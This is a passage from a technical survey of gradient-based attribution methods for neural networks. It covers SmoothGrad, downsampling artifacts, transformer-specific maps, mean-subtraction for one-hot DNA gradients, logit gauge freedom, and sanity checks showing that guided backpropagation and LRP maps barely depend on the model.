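The plain gradient ranked pixels no better than chance. RectGrad did best, though its lead when removing the top pixels was tiny. Because each test trains new networks, the scores measure how much information the pixels carry about the label, which may not be the information the original network used.

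RectGrad's threshold also affects what the map shows. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass at thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Above the 95th, it highlighted mainly the spots on the butterfly's wing.

### Patterns from downsampling

Some noise forms a regular pattern, which random jumps would not produce. Image networks often shrink their feature maps with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. When the filter moves in steps of two, it covers each pixel exactly once, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the output is the sum of all the results, one pixel in each 2 × 2 block has a gradient of −1 and the other three have a gradient of 1. The map therefore shows a regular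 grid even for a uniform image.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, has a similar effect because the gradient flows back only to that value. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that the fine-grained part of the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling layer, and that networks with average-pooling clearly differed from this pattern.

One fix is to shift the gradient by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, then average the four versions. In the small example, every pixel then scores 0.5. Herdt and colleagues also trained replacement layers to imitate the original ones while shrinking the feature maps smoothly. These layers lowered the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 only from 76.15% to 76.05% and made its attribution maps smoother.

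The smoother maps were not clearly more faithful on the two common tests that Herdt and colleagues used. The deletion test removes the highest-scored pixels first and records how quickly the predicted probability falls, with a lower score being better. The insertion test adds those pixels to a blurred image, and a higher score is better. For DeepLIFT maps of hidden layers, the replacement layers improved the insertion score by 2.1% but worsened the deletion score by 11.8%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that downsampling may make the original networks rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, part of the grid correctly describes the network.

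### SmoothGrad averages the gradient

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

With enough samples, this gives the exact gradient of another function. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the average output over noisy copies of x. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

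∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The corners of a ReLU network do not affect this, because a random input almost never lands exactly on one. The function f_σ is a version of the network blurred by mixing its outputs for similar images, not by mixing neighbouring pixels within one image.

For the ripple example, blurring leaves the trend alone and multiplies the ripple by e^(−500,000σ²):

| Noise σ | Remaining share of the ripple | Range of slopes |
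|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 61% | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.002 | 14% | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.0004% | 1.0 |

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand it as a series, which for one input is

f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

and argue that no term in it corresponds to smoothing. But the extra terms together are the smoothing. In the ripple example with σ = 0.001, they reduce the ripple's largest slope from 10 to 10 − 5 + 1.25 − 0.21 + … = 6.07, which agrees with the 61% in the table.

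Smoothing does little against saturation unless the noise is very wide. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) is flat at (1, 1), and noise helps only if it pushes the sum below 1. The smoothed slope is about 0.000001 with σ = 0.15 and only 0.08 with σ = 0.5.

### When smoothing hides something real

A smoothed map better shows how the output responds to changes about as large as the noise. In the ripple example, raising x from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by about 0.5, which matches the smoothed slope of 1.

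Smoothing is the wrong choice for finding small changes that have a large effect. Suppose the output is the sum of the ripple function over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image. If every value rises from 0 to 0.0016, the trend adds 0.0016 per value and the ripple adds another 0.01. Over the whole image, the ripple adds about 1,500 to the output, and a fully smoothed map does not show this. Attackers exploit this kind of sensitivity when they change an image imperceptibly to fool a network.

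*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) describes a trade-off between stability, meaning that the map changes little when the training data change, and fidelity, meaning that the smoothed map stays close to the original. As σ grows, the paper's upper limit on instability falls, while its upper limit on the loss of fidelity rises in proportion to σ. Experiments on standard image datasets also showed the trade-off, which upper limits alone do not prove.

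They recommend prioritizing fidelity when looking for the cause of a wrong prediction, and stability when using a network to learn about the world. Averaging the maps of several trained networks also improves stability but takes much more computation.

### Noise width, sample count and other settings

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They chose both settings by eye, and found that the best noise level varied between images. They had earlier seen the derivatives fluctuate within noise of 0.01. The recommended noise is at least ten times as wide, so SmoothGrad removes much more than those fluctuations.

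Averaging too few samples adds method noise. In the ripple example with σ = 0.005, the true smoothed slope is 1, but the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of 50 samples is typically off by about 1, as much as the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples.

Changing the noise width σ can reverse the ranking of two features. For f = 2x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) at (0, 0), the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.002 gives 2 and 1.4. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain such reversals in terms of frequency, meaning how rapidly the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient amplifies fast variation and averaging over the noise dampens it, so each σ emphasises a different band of frequencies.

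They recommend squaring each gradient before averaging, so positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. The result is no longer the gradient of a blurred network. In the original ripple example, the average squared slope approaches 51 as the noise gets wider, and the ripple contributes 50 of that. Wide noise therefore does not remove the ripple, although their formula for squared gradients implies that it should.

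On ImageNet photographs, squaring improved SmoothGrad's deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried two ways to make the noise width less arbitrary. Choosing it for each image by a fixed rule gave a score of 0.187, and averaging over many widths gave 0.169, so these more consistent methods did somewhat worse than squaring on this test.

Methods that don't use gradients can also be sensitive to their settings. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used square patches to cover parts of an image in which a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide. Patches 5, 17 or 29 pixels wide produced a blank map, because the network still recognised the ball. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches produced larger marked areas. LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed changed. Average scores over a whole dataset hid much of this variation between maps of the same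 image.

Bansal and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. As they increased the number of SmoothGrad samples, the ordinary network's map became more like the resistant network's plain gradient map. In one example, the similarity rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.74 with 800 samples, where 1 means identical. They warn that this similarity could mislead users, since the two networks are very different. The similarity may well be real, if the networks respond alike to larger changes, but smoothing would then hide the sensitivity to small changes that distinguishes them.

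A map therefore means little without its settings. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of the perturbations among the assumptions that a study should report with its maps.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and use attention to combine information from them. SmoothGrad is still in use, and in 2025 Bacha and George justified it by the sharp fluctuations of ReLU gradients, much as Smilkov and colleagues had in 2017. But transformers have their own sources of irregularity.

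Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace one of them to the product rule. Apart from a constant, a transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, such as attention weights. With a single number as input, the layer is f(x) = a(x) · x, and its slope is

f′(x) = a(x) + a′(x) · x

If a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the weight stays between 0.99 and 1.01. But near x = 1, the slope again swings between about −9 and 11, almost entirely because of the second term.

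DAVE drops the second term in every layer. It then computes a map for each of 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the maps back, and averages them. Patterns caused by the patch grid stay fixed while the object turns, so the averaging blurs them out. DAVE then multiplies the averaged map by the input.

The table shows how often the highest score fell within the labelled object, in percent, for four vision transformers:

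| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

SmoothGrad was hardly better than gradient × input, and slightly worse on two of the four networks. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, did much better on three of them. For transformers, averaging noisy gradients therefore seems to help much less than changing the backward pass.

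However, DAVE's maps leave out some of the network's real behaviour. By dropping the second term, DAVE ignores how a change in the input would redirect the network's attention, much as relevance patching does in language models. Wróbel and colleagues also accept that the grid patterns contribute to the network's overall behaviour, but they remove them because the patterns are similar for every image and explain little about any particular prediction.

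*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. In Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image, the window boundaries degraded gradient-based maps.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that scores based on rectangular boxes around objects can be misleading. Grad-CAM and related methods, which build coarse maps from a late layer, scored best on this measure for most networks. When the researchers used the objects' exact outlines instead, they found that much of that advantage came from the boxes being larger than the objects. The DAVE comparison also used boxes, so its percentages may overstate how precisely the maps locate objects. Even a map that locates an object perfectly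 may be unfaithful if the network relied on the background.

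## Gradient directions that training leaves unconstrained

Training uses only real inputs, so the network's slope in a direction in which those inputs never vary can take almost any value without affecting accuracy. That slope still appears in the gradient. Smoothing can average it out if it changes erratically, but not if it is steady.

One-hot DNA is the clearest case, because the four values at each position always add up to 1. Suppose f is a trained network and a second network computes

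h(x) = f(x) + 5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

where the four values belong to position 11 of GATTGCATGCCA. The bracket is 0 for every real sequence, so the two networks always make the same prediction. But all four derivatives at position 11 are 5 higher in h. Gradient × input therefore gives the C at this position an extra score of 5, although changing that letter has the same effect in both networks.

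### Subtracting the mean

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified this source of noise and proposed a correction that takes one line of code. The points whose four values add up to 1 form a plane in four-dimensional space, and the unit vector at right angles to it is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). If G is the gradient at one position and μ is the mean of its four values, then G · n = 2μ. Removing the part of G that points along n gives

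G − (G · n)n = G − 2μ · ½(1, 1, 1, 1) = G − (μ, μ, μ, μ)

The correction therefore subtracts the mean of the four values from each of them.

Suppose the gradient at a position is (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) for A, C, G and T. The mean is 0.6, and subtracting it gives the corrected gradient (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0). The angle α between the original gradient and the plane that contains the data satisfies sin α = |G · n| / ‖G‖ = 1.2/1.26, so α is about 73° and most of the original gradient is perpendicular to that plane.

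If the sequence has an A at this position, the correction lowers its gradient × input score from 0.9 to 0.3. The original score estimated the effect of replacing the A with an empty column, which no sequence contains. The corrected score estimates how much more the A contributes than the average letter. The correction doesn't change the estimates for real substitutions. Changing the A to a C gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 before the correction and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 after it.

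Subtracting the mean is one of several possible conventions. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in simpler models of DNA and proteins, where many sets of parameters give identical predictions. The paper uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for parameter changes that leave the predictions unchanged. *Gaugefixer* (2026) gives a minimal example, a sequence of one letter that can be A or B. A constant of 0 with letter parameters 0 and 2 gives outputs of 0 and 2, and so does a constant of 1 with letter parameters −1 and 1.

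One common convention makes the parameters at each position add up to zero, and another sets the parameters for the letters of a chosen sequence to zero. If the chosen letter is A, the gradient above becomes (0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3). Only the differences between letters are the same under every convention. *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs* (Zamuner and De Los Rios, 2021) had already used the zero-sum convention to make a network's coefficients unique before interpreting them.

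### Where the stray slopes come from

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) traces such slopes to the network's random initial weights. The network has one hidden layer, and its training data lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights orthogonal to all those inputs keeps its random initial value.

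They prove that, with high probability, the gradient in the unsupported directions is no larger than

β · √(2kℓ/m)

where β is the standard deviation of the initial weights, ℓ is the number of unsupported directions, and k of the m hidden units are active. A lower bound of the same form also holds, so doubling the initial weights roughly doubles the stray gradient. An L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, reduces it.

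One-hot DNA nearly fits this theory. Every position contains exactly one 1, so a step of gradient descent changes the sum of a first-layer unit's four weights at each position by the same amount. If those sums start at 0.3 for position 10 and −0.2 for position 11, the gap of 0.5 will remain after training. Majdandzic and colleagues trained with Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. The gaps can therefore change, but no particular gap fits the data better than another. In their experiments, larger initial weights did increase the stray gradients on both synthetic and real data.

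Melamed and colleagues saw a similar effect in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, it took a larger change outside those directions to alter the network's answer. Changes within the 32 directions had almost the same effect as they did with larger initial weights.

Ordinary images do not lie exactly on a plane that the gradient could be projected onto. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance. Removing the other 2,856 from the gradient would discard some real variation along with the noise.

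### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and colleagues created 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 letters with planted motifs. They trained four convolutional networks on them, each with 50 different seeds. The networks had to recognise sequences with motifs from a set of five proteins. Another set of networks learned from real binding data for ten proteins. The table shows how many positions had a gradient at a large angle to the plane in the synthetic data, next to the shares that gradients pointing in random directions would produce:

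| Angle to the plane | Share of positions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The results for real data were similar. Because most angles are small, Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned function is mostly aligned with the plane. Random directions would also give mostly small angles, because the plane contains three of the four dimensions. The measured shares are close to the random ones, so they are weak evidence that training aligns the gradient with the plane.

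On the synthetic data, the correction consistently improved saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which average Integrated Gradients over several shuffled references. One of the three measures favours the correction by design. It compares the map's direction with that of a correct answer whose four values add up to zero at each position, so removing the mean can only bring a positive similarity closer to 1. If the correct letter in the example above is A, the similarity rises from 0.28 to 0.93. The other two measures test whether motif letters score higher than background letters, and the correction doesn't necessarily improve those results.

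Nobody knows the correct map for real data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks instead. Corrected maps were closer to it, especially at positions with large angles. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging cancels most of any offset that varies randomly between networks. The result suggests that the offsets are random, but it can't show that the remaining scores are right. Corrected maps of several published networks also showed cleaner motifs, but the researchers chose examples with large angles and a clear improvement.

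In silico mutagenesis does not need the correction because it only runs the network on real sequences. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) also subtracts the four-letter mean from mutagenesis scores, but this only sets their zero point.

Integrated Gradients needs the correction when the reference is all zeros, because every point on the line except the actual sequence lies off the plane. With a shuffled sequence as the reference, the whole line stays on the plane, and the offset cancels when the scores for all four letters at a position are summed, but it remains if only the score of the letter that is present is kept. SmoothGrad adds noise to each of the four values separately, so it samples points off the plane and keeps the average offset.

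### What the correction cannot repair

The correction often changes the map little to the eye, because many large angles occur at positions with low scores. The largest changes occur where the four values are all positive or all negative. Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw the correction make a map worse and recommend always using it, but they stress that it does not remove other sources of noise.

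Even within the plane, the data do little to constrain the gradient. Real sequences occupy only the corners, where one value is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose a network's output includes the term 5 · x_A · x_C for some position. This term is 0 for every real sequence, because A and C are never both present. But when the sequence has an A at that position, the term adds 5 to the derivative for C. Subtracting the mean changes this contribution from (0, 5, 0, 0) to (−1.25, 3.75, −1.25, −1.25), so the gradient still wrongly suggests that replacing the A with a C would raise the output.

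Running the network with a C in place of the A would reveal the error. Such errors may often be tolerable in practice. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) estimated mutagenesis scores from the gradient, and the estimates agreed with the real scores about as well as different models' scores agree with each other.

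Changes to training could address the cause. Majdandzic and colleagues used the correction as a penalty during training to align the function with the plane. They also suggest adding random noise to the training inputs or training on blends of two sequences (mixup). Noise would supply examples off the plane, but blends of one-hot sequences stay on it, so mixup would mainly help with the region between the corners.

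### Adding the same function to every logit

Classifiers with several outputs have another freedom, which affects images and text as well as DNA. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the gradient of each logit:

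- e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g · e^(fᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = pᵢ
- ∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 2x₁ and −x₁, and x₂ is a corner pixel that neither logit uses. The gradient of the dog logit is (2, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 5), so the corner pixel gets the highest score even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

Perturbation methods have the same problem if they record a single logit. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers the dog logit by 5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy when testing attribution maps by removing pixels.

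A network with a single output, such as one that predicts only whether a protein binds, doesn't have this freedom. Each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, so two networks that output the same probabilities must have the same logits.

Ordinary training may also make little use of the freedom to add a shared function to every logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − tᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weights over the classes at its initial value. With 1,000 classes and independent random initial weights, that average is about 3% as large as a typical single weight. The average logit can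 still change as the earlier layers learn, so this doesn't rule out a large shared function.

### Why logit gradients still have structure

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight the object in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, a description of which images are typical of each class. They treat e^(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the joint probability density of image x and class i. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax probabilities exactly. If all classes are equally common,

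∇fᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(x | class i)

so the gradient shows how to change the image to make it more typical of class i according to the network. Adding g to every logit changes this implicit density but not the classification. Their hypothesis is that gradients look sensible when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested this with score matching, a training penalty that brings the gradient of a model's log-density closer to that of the data. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the average over real images of

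trace(∇²fᵢ) + ½‖∇fᵢ‖²

The first term measures curvature and is low when real images lie near peaks of the density. The second is low when the gradient is small.

They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in four ways. One version rewarded the opposite curvature, and another penalised only the size of the gradient. To judge the implicit density, they started from random inputs, changed them to raise the logit of one class, and counted how often a separate classifier recognised that class in the result:

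| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Opposite curvature | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Gradient size only | 76.6 | 80.1 |

They then removed the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the one trained with the opposite curvature lost the most. For the ordinary network, maps from the first two networks were also better than its own gradient at identifying pixels that could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

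These results show that changing the implicit density changes the gradients, but they don't establish that density is what matters. The gradient penalty alone gave better generated images than score matching, which includes that penalty as one of its terms, so smaller gradients could explain much of the improvement. The results also depended heavily on the weight of an additional stabilising penalty. Raising it tenfold reduced the share of recognised images from 73% to 41%, and lowering it tenfold reduced the share to 3%.

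The ordinary network is a problem for the hypothesis too, because it assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they cannot explain why ordinary training would align the implicit density with the data.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, build on this account by splitting the logit gradient into two parts:

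∇fᵢ = ∇ log pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

One part of the logit gradient is the same for every class and describes how typical the image is overall. In networks trained on images that combined a digit with an uninformative square pattern, penalising this shared part reduced the size of the Integrated Gradients scores on the pattern from 3.66 to 2.26. Penalising the whole logit gradient reduced it only to 3.46. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 93.1% with the first penalty and to 94.6% with the second. The measure does not adjust for the overall size of the scores, so some of the reduction may come from smaller logits.

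However, the shared part isn't all noise. In the dog and cat example, the dog's probability is 99.99% at x₁ = 3. The derivative of the dog logit with respect to x₁ is 2. The log-probability accounts for 0.0004 of this, and the shared part for almost all the rest. The log-probability's contribution is tiny because the dog's probability can hardly rise further, even though x₁ is the only feature that separates the two classes.

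### Logits, probabilities or differences

Lerma and Lucas argue that attribution methods should generally explain probabilities, since the network's training loss depends on them. Their formula for the gradient of a probability can be written as

∇p_c = p_c · Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(f_c − fⱼ), summed over all other classes j

The softmax probability depends only on differences between logits, so any function added to all of them cancels. However, the probability saturates as the logits move apart, which shrinks its gradient. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.105 when the logits differ by 2 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10.

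With two classes, the factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change their ranking within one image. But it makes scores hard to compare between images, and a confident prediction can produce a map close to zero everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can easily dominate the similarly small gradients of the loss. With more classes, the most probable of the other classes also gets the most weight. If the others have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, the first gets 90% of it.

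Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods that have vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which they say may do better with logits. Vanishing gradients affect Integrated Gradients less because it averages along a path on which the probability still changes. But explaining probabilities brings back the problem Shrikumar and colleagues described, where a feature's score shrinks because another feature has already brought the probability close to 1.

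Using the logarithm of the probability removes the factor p_c but not the saturation near 1. Lerma and Lucas tried it with two methods and mostly saw no noticeable difference from plain probabilities. The log-odds avoid both problems:

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = f_c − log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ), summed over all other classes j

| What the map explains | Changes if g is added to all logits | Shrinks as the probability nears 1 |
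|---|---|---|
| One logit | Yes | No |
| Probability | No | Yes |
| Log-probability | No | Yes |
| Log-odds | No | No |
| Difference between two logits | No | No |

With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* uses this difference to explain why a network classifies an RNA sequence as protein-coding or not. The earlier example with John and Mary uses the difference between the logits for the two names.

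With more than two classes, a logit difference requires choosing which class to compare against, and the map depends on that choice. If fur raises the logits for "dog" and "wolf" equally, it scores zero in a map of dog against wolf. That score is correct because fur doesn't help distinguish the two, but a reader who expected the map to mark the whole animal would find most of it missing. In a map of dog against car, the same fur could have the highest score.

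## Methods whose maps barely depend on the model

A clean map can mislead as much as a noisy one. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two older methods for image networks, often draw sharp outlines of an object where the saliency map shows scattered dots. They do this by changing the backward pass at each ReLU unit. The ordinary gradient passes through a unit if the unit is active. DeconvNet ignores the unit's activity and lets the gradient pass if the gradient itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. The table applies these rules to the four units from the RectGrad example:

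| Activation | Gradient received | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Both methods drop the −100, the strongest evidence against the class.

### Copying the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a network with one layer of many random convolutional filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class approximates the input image.

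A patch of two pixels with values (2, 0) shows why. Suppose the network has 100 units with each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unit adds to the class's logit with a random weight of 1 or −1. Only units with the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Guided backpropagation keeps those with a positive weight, about 50 of each kind, and adds up their filters:

50 · (1, 1) + 50 · (1, −1) = (100, 0)

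Guided backpropagation produces a brighter copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient also subtracts the filters of active units with negative weights, so almost everything cancels, leaving a random remainder of about 14 in each pixel. For another class, with other random weights, the gradient would be completely different, but the guided backpropagation map would hardly change. The noisy gradient is the faithful map here because the network is random, while the clean copy is noise from the method.

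The copy is sharp because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand units for a good reconstruction. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Without max-pooling, DeconvNet produces only random noise in such a network, because it doesn't use information about which units are active. Max-pooling restores some of that information by sending the signal mostly to active units.

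Trained networks reconstruct only part of the image. Their first layers respond mainly to edges, so smooth areas disappear and outlines remain. The parts that survive depend on the convolutional layers and hardly at all on the class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs, and the saliency maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, but the other two maps stayed almost the same.

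### Multiplying non-negative matrices

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation lose information about the class for a related reason. Under the z⁺ rule, a unit j passes its score back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

share of input i = max(0, wᵢⱼhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖⱼhₖ)

where hᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ is its weight. The shares are never negative, and they add up to 1. Suppose a layer has two units. One passes 70% of its score to input 1 and 30% to input 2, and the other passes 40% and 60%. As a matrix with one column per unit, the layer is

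A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If every layer has this matrix, the scores for two classes that start at different units are the columns of A, A², A³ and so on:

| Layers | Class 1 | Class 2 | Angle between them | Angle if 0.4 becomes −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 33° | 100° |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 10° | 109° |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 3° | 108° |
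| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.3° | 89° |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map. A single negative entry is enough to keep them apart.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens in general. Under mild conditions, a product of more and more non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The later layers can then change only the overall size of the scores, and rescaling the map for display removes that change. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical for a picture containing both animals.

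To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random signals and recorded the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They combined this with the theory to sort the methods:

| Method | Converges? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes | They use the z⁺ rule |
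| LRP-α2β1 | Yes, in tests | It subtracts negative shares, but gives positive ones twice the weight |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, in tests | It multiplies the weights by signal directions learned from the data |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes, in tests | They remove negative or low-scoring signals |
| LRP-z | No | It equals gradient × input in simple ReLU networks |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions can turn into each other |
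| DeepLIFT without this mixing | Yes | Each chain of matrices becomes non-negative |

The converging methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. RectGrad is one of them, even though it did best in the retraining test by Kim and colleagues.

Convergence is weaker in convolutional layers because each unit receives input from only a small area. A common compromise uses LRP-z in the final dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting maps respond to the later layers, but mainly through whole regions becoming stronger or weaker. The fine detail within each region stays the same, so a reader should not take it as specific to the class.

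Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test images contain only one object. If an image shows only a dog, any map that marks the dog looks right.

### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the map with the original after each step. Another version randomises only one layer. Randomisation destroys what the network has learned, so a method that describes the network should produce a different map.

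The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network can only memorise these labels, so it gets more than 95% of them right in training but does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The weight test covered the image network Inception v3 and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Similarity measures included the rank correlation of the scores, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

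| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object's shape remains | Signs change, but the object's shape remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

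Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test. Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in the code had exaggerated guided backpropagation's failure by keeping its maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which is enough to show that it does not explain the choice of class.

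*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that didn't modify the gradient were sensitive to it.

### How the similarity measure affects the result

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the comparison treats signs and black pixels. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) objected that this comparison used absolute values and included black pixels, which had to score zero.

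With a black reference, the pixels that must score zero are the black ones, which make up about 80% of a typical MNIST image. If two maps share zeros at a fraction p of the pixels and are otherwise unrelated, the rank correlation of their absolute values is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.8, the correlation is 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since two random maps multiplied by the same image had a correlation of 0.42. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero.

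Integrated Gradients depends on the model's weights. But many published heat maps show absolute values, and such a map may mostly show the input image. In the Inception experiment, a bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers.

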